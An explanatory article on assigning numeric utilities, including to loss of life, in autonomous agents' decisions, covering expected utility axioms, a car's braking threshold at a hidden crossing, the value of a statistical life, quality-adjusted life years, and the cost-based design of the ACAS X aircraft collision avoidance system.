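# Assigning numeric utilities to outcomes, including loss of life, in autonomous agents' decisions

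## What does a utility number tell an agent to do?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a self-driving car, an aircraft's collision avoidance computer, or a language model that moves money on someone's behalf. It rarely knows what an action will lead to. A car that drives past an obstructed crossing without braking will almost always save a few seconds, but very rarely it will kill someone. The agent, or the engineers who built it, must weigh the small, certain loss from braking against a tiny chance of a terrible one. The standard method in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences should guide its choices, is to give each possible outcome a number, weight the numbers by probability, and take the action with the highest total. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern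 gave it its modern form in the 1940s.

An outcome is a way things may turn out after the agent acts, described in as much detail as the decision needs. An action under risk amounts to a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. A utility is a number given to an outcome so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. The expected utility of an action is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

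EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

*Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent that assigns utility 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. A coin toss between chocolate and no ice cream has an expected utility of 4, so the agent prefers to have vanilla for certain. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble has an expected utility of 5.6, and the agent prefers it to vanilla.

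An agent that chooses between risky options by their average utility needs numbers that record more than an order of preference. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss comes out ahead. But if the numbers record only how the outcomes rank, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second toss would come out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this case to show why choice under risk requires numbers in which the distances between outcomes are meaningful.

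### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived those distances from preferences. They identified four conditions, or axioms, that an agent's ranking of lotteries must meet for some set of utilities to reproduce it.

Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Preferences and Utility*, defends this on the ground that an agent has to act, and in acting it puts one option ahead of the other, even unintentionally. That is persuasive if a preference is only a disposition to choose. But if a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, as most philosophers hold, an agent may simply have no judgment. For example, someone may be unable to say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty,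 which is different from finding the two equally good.

Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence is the money pump argument. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. It ends up with what it started with, but less money. Some writers predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be open to such trades. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Harris summarised for the Global Priorities Institute, Adam Bales denies that AI systems will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding it amounts to maximising expected utility, and that knowing an agent maximises expected utility would let anyone predict its behaviour.

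Continuity concerns three outcomes, one best, one worst and one in between. There must be some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good, to the agent, as having the middle one for certain. (Some people reject this where the worst outcome is a death.)

Independence means that mixing the same third thing into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, doesn't change the ranking. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Many people violate independence, even though it sounds hard to deny when put this way. Offered a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89%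 chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, they take the 10% chance. No utilities fit both choices. Once the terms shared by both options are cancelled, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5m) + 0.01 × u($0), while the second implies that it is smaller. The economist Maurice Allais published the puzzle in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their choices or the axiom should be given up.

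The theorem is that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are derived from the preferences, and the theorem doesn't restrict what those preferences are for. An agent that would accept any number of deaths to save a second of travel time can satisfy the axioms. According to Arbital, the number only measures how strongly the agent pursues one thing relative to others; utility isn't a separate good that the agent uses outcomes to get.

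Engineers usually work in the opposite direction, writing down the numbers first. This commits the agent to a preference between every pair of gambles over those outcomes, including many that nobody on the team has thought about.

### What the scale leaves open

Many sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her indifference point is the probability of Cardiff at which a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that probability is three quarters, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff can be chosen freely, but her indifference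 point then determines Bangkok's.

If the utilities u represent an agent's preferences, then so do the utilities au + b, for any positive a and any b, and no others do. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, but describe the same temperatures. Changing the scale in this way preserves the ratio between any two differences in utility. In the ice cream example, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla, and it stays 60% after doubling all the utilities or adding five to each.

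A utility of −1000 for a death means nothing by itself. If a system assigns 0 to an undisturbed trip and −1 to a short delay, it treats a death as being as bad as a thousand delays, or a million if the delay is assigned −0.001 instead. Finding −1000 in one manufacturer's code and −10,000 in another's is not enough alone to tell which car is more careful, because each system has its own zero and unit.

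### A crossing hidden by a parked van

A vehicle nears a crossing where a parked van hides the near side, and someone may be about to step out. If the vehicle brakes, there is a certain loss of c, from the delay and the passengers' discomfort. If it proceeds, it kills a person with probability p, a loss of L, and otherwise there is no loss. Assume that braking removes the risk entirely and adds none of its own, such as a collision from behind.

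With an undisturbed passage at 0, braking has a utility of −c. Proceeding has an expected utility of p × (−L) + (1 − p) × 0, which is −pL. The vehicle should brake when −c is greater than −pL, and so when

p > c/L

The agent takes the precaution when the probability of harm exceeds c/L, the threshold probability. With c = 1 and L = 1,000,000, the threshold is one in a million. If the vehicle uses its sensors and map to estimate the chance of a death at one in 100,000, proceeding has an expected loss of 10 and braking has a loss of 1, so it brakes. At one in ten million, the expected loss from proceeding is 0.1, so it drives on. If braking left some risk q, the vehicle would compare c/L with the reduction in risk, p − q.

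Changing the scale makes no difference to any of this, as long as all three numbers change together.

| Scale | Gets through safely | Brakes | Kills someone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1 | −1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Everything doubled, then raised by 500 | 500 | 498 | −1,999,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Squeezed to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Original, with only the death changed | 0 | −1 | −1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

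On any scale, the threshold is the difference in utility between a safe passage and braking, divided by the difference between a safe passage and a death. On the doubled scale, that is 2 divided by 2,000,000. A death can even have a utility of zero, as it does on the squeezed scale, without making the vehicle more willing to cause one. In the last row, only one utility has changed, and the vehicle now drives on at risks up to a thousand times higher.

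On the squeezed scale, the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0, so braking's utility of 0.999999 is also the chance of a safe passage at which the vehicle would be indifferent between braking and taking the gamble. A designer who finds "minus one million" hard to think about can instead decide at what risk the vehicle should start braking, and work out the same utilities from that.

Forecasters have long had the same rule. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it for users of weather forecasts, such as a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. If evacuation costs a tenth of what the storm would destroy, the governor should order it once the forecast probability passes 10%. They acknowledge that the loss in such a case includes human suffering, and that the method requires assuming the loss can, in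 principle, have a numerical value. They add that a user who has no forecast, and knows only how often the bad weather comes on average, must either always take the precaution or never take it. A car that could not tell one obstructed crossing from another would be in the same position. It would brake at all of them if the average risk was above c/L, and at none if it was below. A car that can tell them apart compares its estimate of p for each crossing with that threshold, so an error in either the estimate or the costs can produce the wrong action.

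### Rewards, costs and whole journeys

A car makes many such choices on one drive, and its early actions affect which situations it meets later. Its designers therefore need a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. "Brake whenever p exceeds one in a million" is part of such a policy. To get a good policy from a learning or planning program, designers commonly write a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. The sum of these numbers over a whole run serves as the run's utility. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, which the agent minimises. In the crossing example, c and L were costs, and −c and −L were the utilities. Many reward functions also include a discount, which makes later steps count for less.

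A sum of rewards is more restrictive than a utility for the whole run. Bowling and colleagues point out that, given the four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the run so far, but that change may depend on everything that happened before. For the reward to depend on the latest step alone, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Its simplest version, without discounting, requires that if a given extra step is added to the start of one of two equally likely runs, the agent does not care which run gets it. Passengers who shrug off one hard stop but are badly shaken by a second have preferences that break the axiom, because the harm in a stop depends on whether there has been one already. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a compatible result in a different way in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They show that if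 past events do not affect an agent's preferences about the future, its utility takes the form of a reward for each step plus a multiplier on whatever follows, and that a plain sum needs a stronger assumption. The designer can often avoid the difficulty by including some memory in the "situation", such as the number of hard stops so far.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out a different limitation, which comes from completeness. A reward function can express a designer's goals only if they can all be compared with one another.

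Rewards also differ from utilities in their scale. Adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices, but adding the same amount to the reward for every step can, because runs differ in length. Suppose each step of a journey has a reward of −1. A ten-step route totals −10 and a twenty-step route −20, so the car takes the short one. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the totals become +10 and +20, and the car takes the long one. Under Bowling and colleagues' theorem, a designer can therefore multiply all step rewards by a positive number but cannot shift them. Whether a crash penalty is large enough also depends on the length of the run. If a crash has a reward of −1,000 and ends the run, and 2,000 steps at −1 each still lie ahead, then crashing at once gives a higher total than finishing the journey.

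### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

Suppose the engineers never write a value for L. They tune the car until its driving seems about right, and it ends up braking at hidden crossings only when its own estimate of the risk is above one in a million. It behaves exactly as a car with c = 1 and L = 1,000,000 would, so an observer can describe it as trading one death against a million stops, whether or not any such figure appears in the software.

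Choices normally reveal only a range for the figure. An observer who sees the car brake at a risk of one in 500,000, and drive on at one in two million, can conclude that it treats a death as between 500,000 and two million times as bad as a stop. The observer also has to know the car's own estimate of the risk. A car that brakes early may have a high L, or a poor sensor and an inflated p, and a single stop is equally good evidence for both. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can in principle reveal an agent's probabilities and utilities together, but his theorem assumes preferences over a vast range of acts, including some that nobody could perform.

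The usefulness of such a description depends on what behaviour it rules out. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems (2024)* notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the outcomes are entire histories of action. A car that brakes on Tuesdays and accelerates on Wednesdays maximises the utility function that gives 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. *Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* proposes a stricter test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. By that test, the million-to-one trade-off is a good description of the car if it was inferred from the car's behaviour at some crossings and correctly predicts its behaviour at others.

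Utilities assigned to outcomes can't describe a car's choices if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if its choices depend on something that doesn't affect the outcomes. People's choices can have the same problem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked subjects about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 22% chose the certain one. No utility assigned to the number of survivors can explain both results, because that number is the same under either wording.

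Language models show similar trouble, to a degree that depends on what they are asked. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about the breach of a different moral principle, and asked which breach was worse. They used twelve sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity in two orders of presentation. None of the models made transitive choices in all twelve. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the choices loosely fitted a single ranking, with the model favouring the higher-ranked breach at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 combinations fitted one when the threshold was nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Pooling the twelve sets hid nearly all of this inconsistency.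 Four of the five models then seemed to share almost the same orderly ranking, which matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues took each answer from the first word fragment the model would produce, with its reasoning mode off, so the result may not carry over to models that deliberate before they answer.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) also forced a one-token answer, and found much more consistent preferences. Their twelve models chose between investments described by an average return and a measure of risk. Transitivity and continuity held perfectly or nearly so. Comparing two pairs of figures is far simpler than comparing two stories, which may explain much of the difference. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third investment that was plainly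 worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The models mostly kept the same order of preference, but the strength of their preferences varied. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a trade-off from a model's choices, because a threshold such as c/L depends on strength. A model could always rank a death as worse than a delay and still begin to brake at a different risk when the two options change places in the prompt.

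## Can a death be given a finite number?

Many people feel that no amount of saved time could justify killing someone, which conflicts with giving a death a finite negative utility. If a death has a utility of −1,000,000 and a short delay has a utility of −1, an agent that adds up utilities will treat 1,000,001 short delays as worse than a death. If a death instead has a utility of negative infinity, no number of delays could be as bad, so the agent would seemingly never trade a life for convenience.

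### What an infinite cost does to choices

The car at the hidden crossing brakes when the probability p of killing someone is greater than c/L, the disutility of braking divided by the disutility of a death. If L is infinite, c/L is zero, and the car brakes wherever there is any chance that someone is about to step out. This threshold leaves out the risk of death from braking, q, which arises because the vehicle behind may run into the car. When q is included, braking has an expected utility of −c − q × ∞, which is −∞. Proceeding has an expected utility of p × (−∞), which is also −∞ for any p above zero. The two actions tie, whether p is one in ten or one in ten billion.

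An agent that assigns a death a utility of minus infinity therefore can't prefer a smaller chance of killing someone to a larger one, or one death to a hundred. Almost everything a car does carries some chance of a death, even pulling over and stopping, so nearly all of its options score minus infinity. Standard computer arithmetic treats these scores as equal, so a program that compares them finds a tie and takes whichever action its code lists first.

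A designer could instead rank actions by their probability of death and use delay only to break ties. This is a form of lexical priority, in which no amount of a lower good outweighs any amount of a higher one. The agent would choose a small risk of death over a large one, but it would also wait an hour to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a death.

### Small risks and certain death

Assigning death a utility of minus infinity also violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between arriving ten minutes early and dying on the way could then be exactly as good to a traveller as arriving on time for certain.

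The usual argument for a finite number is that people routinely accept small risks of death for small gains. They drive across town to buy a cheaper television. They run marathons, which carry about a seven-in-a-million chance of death according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. A runner who knowingly accepts that risk to enjoy the race treats her death as finitely bad, at most about 143,000 times as bad as missing the race (1 divided by seven millionths).

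People often get into a car without thinking about the risk of dying. They haven't weighed death against anything, so their behaviour alone is weak evidence of how they value it. But most people would probably still make the trip if they knew the probability of dying, and anyone who refused every such risk would have to give up nearly everything.

A more serious objection arises when the risk grows. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (2013, first presented in 1988) imagines someone who would want $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death. If the price rises in proportion to the risk, that person should agree to be killed for $10 million, which Heckerman calls absurd. If people have a price for small risks but none for certain death, a finite number may seem unable to describe how they value their lives.

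A death can have a finite utility even for someone who would refuse any sum of money to accept certain death, because money adds less utility the more of it she has. Suppose that being dead has a utility of 0 for her, being alive with her present wealth has a utility of 0.8, and no amount of money could raise her utility above 1. To accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, she needs a payment that raises her utility by about 0.8 millionths. For a two-in-a-million risk she needs about twice as much money, since small payments add utility at a nearly constant rate. Larger risks require larger payments, and each further dollar adds less utility. At a risk of 20%, even unlimited money would give her only an 80% chance of a utility of 1, which is worth the 0.8 she already has. Above 20% she refuses any sum. Her utilities are still finite, and they satisfy continuity, which requires only that some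 risk be small enough to accept.

Ronald Howard, an engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, developed a fuller model of this kind in 1980. In its simple version, an analyst asks how much consumption a person would give up for a longer life, how well they can turn cash today into income later, and what their risk attitude is, meaning how they rank gambles with the same average result but different spreads. According to Heckerman, the model prices a risk in proportion to its size up to about a one in 1,000 chance of death. Beyond that, the price is far from proportional, and above some maximum risk the person would not accept any amount of money.

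The person's small-risk value of life is the price per unit of risk along the straight part. A value of $10 million means that the person would pay about $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Howard called a micromort. It does not mean that they would agree to die for $10 million. According to the online mathematics magazine Plus, a general anaesthetic carries about ten micromorts, excluding the operation itself.

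Some people may still insist that they would not accept any risk of death, however small, to gain a penny. At $10 per micromort, a penny pays for a risk of one in a billion. People struggle to form reliable intuitions about a chance that small, and a reaction to the word "death" probably explains much of their refusal.

The continuity argument has a different weakness when applied to cars. It starts from risks that people take with their own lives, but a car that drives past the van puts a pedestrian at risk to save its passengers time. Someone's willingness to accept a risk for $10 doesn't show that others may impose that risk on them to gain $10 for themselves. One reply is that pedestrians also ride in cars and receive deliveries, and that a rule against imposing any risk would end driving. This supports using some finite number, but it doesn't settle which one or who should choose it.

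### Utilities measured in chances of death

Heckerman needed a scale of this kind for Pathfinder, a program that he and his colleagues built in the 1980s to help pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Some wrong diagnoses do little harm. If a pathologist mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. But if the pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, the patient misses a treatment with a 90% chance of a cure, and by the time major symptoms appear, the chance has fallen below 20%. To judge how much harm the program's errors would do, Heckerman had to put both mistakes on one scale.

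Heckerman used the chance of an immediate, painless death as the unit. For serious errors, he asked the project's expert pathologist to imagine having the disease and being misdiagnosed, and to say what chance of such a death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor errors, Heckerman asked how much the expert would pay to avoid them, then used the expert's small-risk value of life to convert the dollars into chances of death. For example, the expert said he would pay $100 to avoid needless antibiotics.

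To find the small-risk value of life, Heckerman asked what the expert would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. The answers agreed with a linear model to within a factor of two and gave a median value of $10 million. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) reports the same range of risks and the same agreement, but a median of $20 million. The antibiotics are equivalent to ten micromorts at $10 million and five at $20 million. The expert assessed the serious errors directly in chances of death, so those assessments don't depend on which median is used.

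This is weaker support for a straight line than it appears, because only one person answered and every risk he priced was at least one in 1,000, where Howard's model begins to depart from a straight line. Heckerman then used the result to convert inconveniences worth a few micromorts, which are hundreds of times smaller than the smallest risk the expert had priced.

The number of judgments was also a problem, because 51 diseases give 2,601 combinations of a true disease and a diagnosis, and each needs a utility. The expert grouped diseases that had the same treatment and prognosis, such as the nine types of Hodgkin's disease, which left 26 groups and 676 utilities. The 1991 account covers about 60 diseases in 36 groups, with 1,296 utilities. Heckerman and the expert avoided assessing more than 80% of these directly by breaking them into parts, such as the harm of delaying the right treatment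 and the harm of an unnecessary one. Building the whole utility model took about 60 hours.

The expert first ranked the diseases by how bad each would be with a correct diagnosis, then revised the ranking considerably as he put numbers on them. About halfway through, he said, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" He also had motives that a patient would not share, including embarrassment at a wrong diagnosis and fear of a lawsuit, and Heckerman asked him to set these aside. The utilities were still his own, and a patient of a different age or state of health might have given others.

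The finished scale let Heckerman decide whether a better program was worth the work. Across 53 cases, the average loss per patient from errors was 340 micromorts with the older version and 16 with the newer one. At $20 per micromort, he valued the improvement at about $6,000 per patient, enough to justify the extra building time and the 60 hours of utility assessment after seven cases. The estimate is rough because the older version chose the best diagnosis in 47 cases and the newer one in 50, so a few bad errors account for nearly all of the difference.

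In the 1988 study, the average patient's illness was as bad as a 20% chance of immediate death, or about 206,000 micromorts. A micromort has a fixed dollar price only when the total risk is far smaller, so this figure can't be converted into money at that price. The figure is still valid as a utility, because expected utility is proportional to probability however large the risk is.

### The value of a statistical life

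A carmaker that chooses one setting for a whole fleet needs a figure for a population rather than for one person. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million, or $13 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death).

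The name "value of a statistical life" can mislead. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to value a life* explains that the figure comes from what people are likely to pay for a small reduction in their own risk, though many people take it for what a life is worth morally.

Most estimates that US agencies use come from wages. If two jobs differ only in that one pays $1,300 more per year and carries an extra one-in-10,000 annual chance of death, workers who take the riskier job are accepting $13 million per expected death. This assumes that they know the risk and have other jobs to choose from. Researchers also use surveys and purchases of safety products. These methods work poorly for children, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), because children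 don't hold jobs or control money.

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method. The department still uses this method and adjusts the figure each year for changes in prices and real incomes.

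In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which had made up most or all of the monetised benefits of many air rules. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given a false sense of precision. It had often used an average benefit per ton of pollution, which ignored differences in where people live and in local atmospheric chemistry, and it said health effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner. The agency said it would keep counting tons of emissions. The same analysis still gave dollar figures for what the rule would cost or save turbine operators.

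W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that the Environmental Protection Agency's use of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty and that the value of a statistical life is the best way to price reductions in mortality. An agency spokesperson told Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that leaving out a money value does not mean ignoring the health effects. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May that it was working on a new figure.

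This dispute is more about how many deaths a ton of pollution causes than about how much a death should count. The agency is right that a single figure can hide a great deal of uncertainty, but a range would show that uncertainty and still count the deaths. An official can still consider a benefit that has no dollar value, but a car that decides by adding up numeric penalties treats anything its designers leave out as zero.

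### Should every death count the same?

Health services in several countries use a different measure, the quality-adjusted life year. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and states worse than death have negative values. A year in some state of ill health counts as 0.7 if a person is indifferent between that year and a gamble with a 70% chance of a healthy year and a 30% chance of death. A treatment that gives someone ten such years therefore yields seven quality-adjusted life years. If the treatment costs $140,000, each quality-adjusted life year costs $20,000, and a health service can compare that figure with the figures for other treatments.

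Disabled people object that the measure undervalues their lives. Suppose a year of blindness counts as 0.7. Extending a blind patient's life by ten years then counts as 7, while doing the same for a sighted patient counts as 10. If the treatments cost the same and there is money for only one, the sighted patient gets it. The 0.7 may also be wrong, because sighted people tend to imagine losing their sight and relearning everything, rather than living as someone who adapted long ago. Blind people might give a higher number, but if a year of blindness counted as 1, the measure would give no value to curing blindness. One possible fix is to count every added year of life as 1 for everyone, and use the lower weights only to value improvements in health. The measure would then no longer rank patients' lives by disability, but it would give the same year two different values.

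If a car weighted deaths by the quality-adjusted years lost, it would brake at a lower risk of hitting a healthy twenty-year-old than of hitting an eighty-year-old in a wheelchair. A single value for every death avoids this. US agencies have generally used one, and recent attempts to depart from it have gone badly. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for children in its sensitivity analyses, to $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, arguing in the Federal Register (2026) that the doubling rested on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States, and that it halved a person's value on their eighteenth birthday. In a passage reprinted in the withdrawal notice, Kniesner and Viscusi recall the outcry when the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65 in 2003.

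Income raises a similar problem. Richer people can pay more to reduce their risks, so a value based strictly on willingness to pay would put more safety equipment in rich districts. Agencies deal with this by using one average figure for everyone. That average still varies by country, and a carmaker that used local values would sell less cautious cars where people are poorer. But a high uniform value can make poor people pay for safety when they would rather spend the money on something else. In the crossing example, the effect of income partly cancels out because richer people also value their time more. If c and L both double, the threshold c/L stays the same. The effect doesn't cancel out when the passenger is rich and the pedestrian is poor, so a car that used each person's own willingness to pay would brake less readily for the poorer person.

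Another objection concerns identifiable victims. People will often spend far more to rescue a particular child trapped in a well than to prevent one expected death among strangers. If they are right to do so, a figure derived from tiny risks to strangers is too low for a person the car has detected.

Most of the difference in the car's behaviour comes from probability, though. If the car has a 50% chance of killing a child in the road unless it brakes, the expected loss at $13 million per death is $6.5 million, while braking costs a few cents in delay. The car therefore brakes even if it places no extra value on visible people. Spending ten times as much on identified victims also saves fewer lives. A city that spends $130 million to rescue one trapped miner could have prevented ten expected deaths at $13 million each.

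Defenders of the rescue can answer that a person facing near-certain death has a stronger claim than any one of 100,000 people who each face a one-in-100,000 risk, and that these small risks shouldn't simply be added together to outweigh his. Howard's model partly supports this argument, since the price a person puts on each unit of risk rises as the risk grows. The $13 million is a reasonable price for an expected death when the risk is spread thinly over many people, but it understates what the person in front of the car would pay to be safe.

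### The crossing in dollars

A designer who writes costs in dollars can now fill in the crossing example. USDOT's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* covers travel time as well as deaths, so pricing both is ordinary practice in transport planning. For illustration, take $20 an hour for the passenger's time and $13 million for a death. If braking costs ten seconds, then

c = $20 × 10/3,600 ≈ $0.056

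c/L = $0.056/$13,000,000 ≈ 4.3 in a billion

Braking is worth the delay if it reduces the chance of a death by more than about four in a billion, or 0.004 micromorts. The earlier example treated a death as a million times as bad as a stop. If the only harm from a stop were this ten-second delay, that ratio would imply a value of about $56,000 for a life, and the car would accept more than 200 times as much risk to avoid stopping.

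The choice among the larger figures makes much less difference. (The Pathfinder amounts are in the dollars of the time, so they would be higher today.)

| Source of the figure | Value per death | Price of a micromort | Risk equal to ten seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder's expert, 1988 account | $10 million | $10 | 5.6 in a billion |
| Illustrative value | $13 million | $13 | 4.3 in a billion |
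| USDOT, base year 2025 | $14.2 million | $14.20 | 3.9 in a billion |
| Pathfinder's expert, 1991 account | $20 million | $20 | 2.8 in a billion |

At any of these values, the danger that braking adds is likely to matter more than the time it takes. If braking hard raises the chance of a fatal rear-end collision by one in 100 million, the added risk costs 13 cents at $13 million per death, more than twice as much as the ten-second delay. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $5,000 car repair bill costs another five cents, about as much as the delay.

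The car should therefore brake when p − q is greater than about four in a billion, plus a little for repairs. If the hidden pedestrian faces a risk of three in 100 million and braking adds a risk of one in 100 million, the difference is well above that threshold and the car should brake. If braking adds four in 100 million, the car should keep going, and raising the value of a life strengthens the case for that. An infinite value would leave the car unable to choose in either case. With a finite value in the millions, the decision depends mostly on whether the designers have estimated the two risks well enough to know which is larger.

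## How were the costs set in an aircraft collision avoidance system?

Aviation engineers have built the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) around explicit numeric costs, some of which they have published. ACAS X is the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. About 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry TCAS, according to Suchy (2024) in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*.

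TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft would soon pass too close, it picks the direction, up or down, that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that more than 80% of its alerts come during normal operations, most often when two aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically, as their pilots intended. The rules are also hard to change. The latest version made only a few changes but took nearly six years.

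In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues noted that nobody could still explain why some of the rules were there. They proposed that engineers write down a model of how aircraft move and a cost for each unwanted event, then have a computer work out when to alert. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had begun formal research on this approach in 2009.

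### From costs to a table of advisories

Kochenderfer (2011) simplifies the problem to two aircraft approaching head-on. Five variables describe the state: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the number of seconds until they pass, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot will take to act on it. Kochenderfer divides altitude into steps of 100 feet, vertical speed into steps of 250 feet per minute, and time into steps of one second, up to 40 seconds. With 23 possible advisory states, this gives 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million states.

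Once a second, the system can stay silent or advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. After a first advisory, it can also strengthen the instruction to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse its direction or end it. In the model, the pilot starts to respond five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. When no pilot is following an advisory, the model draws the aircraft's vertical accelerations at random each second from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. Both aircraft will probably carry on roughly as they are, but they may move towards each other.

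A method called dynamic programming turns this model into a policy. It starts at the moment when the aircraft pass, where the cost is 1 if they are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 0 if they are not. The program then steps back one second. For each state and each available advisory, it adds the immediate cost of the advisory to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. It records the lowest total, steps back another second, and uses the totals it has just computed:

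J<sub>k</sub>(s) = min<sub>a</sub> [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J<sub>k−1</sub>(s′) ]

Here J<sub>k</sub>(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds to go, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states. Suppose silence has no immediate cost and is equally likely to lead to a state with an expected cost of 0.05 or a safe state with a cost of 0. Its expected cost is then 0.025. If telling the pilot to climb has an immediate cost of 0.01 and leads to states with an average expected cost of 0.004, its expected cost is 0.014, so it is the better action.

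Kochenderfer's program filled the whole table in less than a minute. In flight, the exact state is uncertain because the sensors are imperfect, so the computer averages the table's costs over the states the aircraft might be in and gives the advisory with the lowest average.

The costs and the model produce some behaviour that nobody specified. The simplified system never starts an alert in the last five seconds, because the pilot could not respond in time and the alert would add a cost without preventing anything. When the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the system delays alerting until it is clearer which will end up higher, since an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

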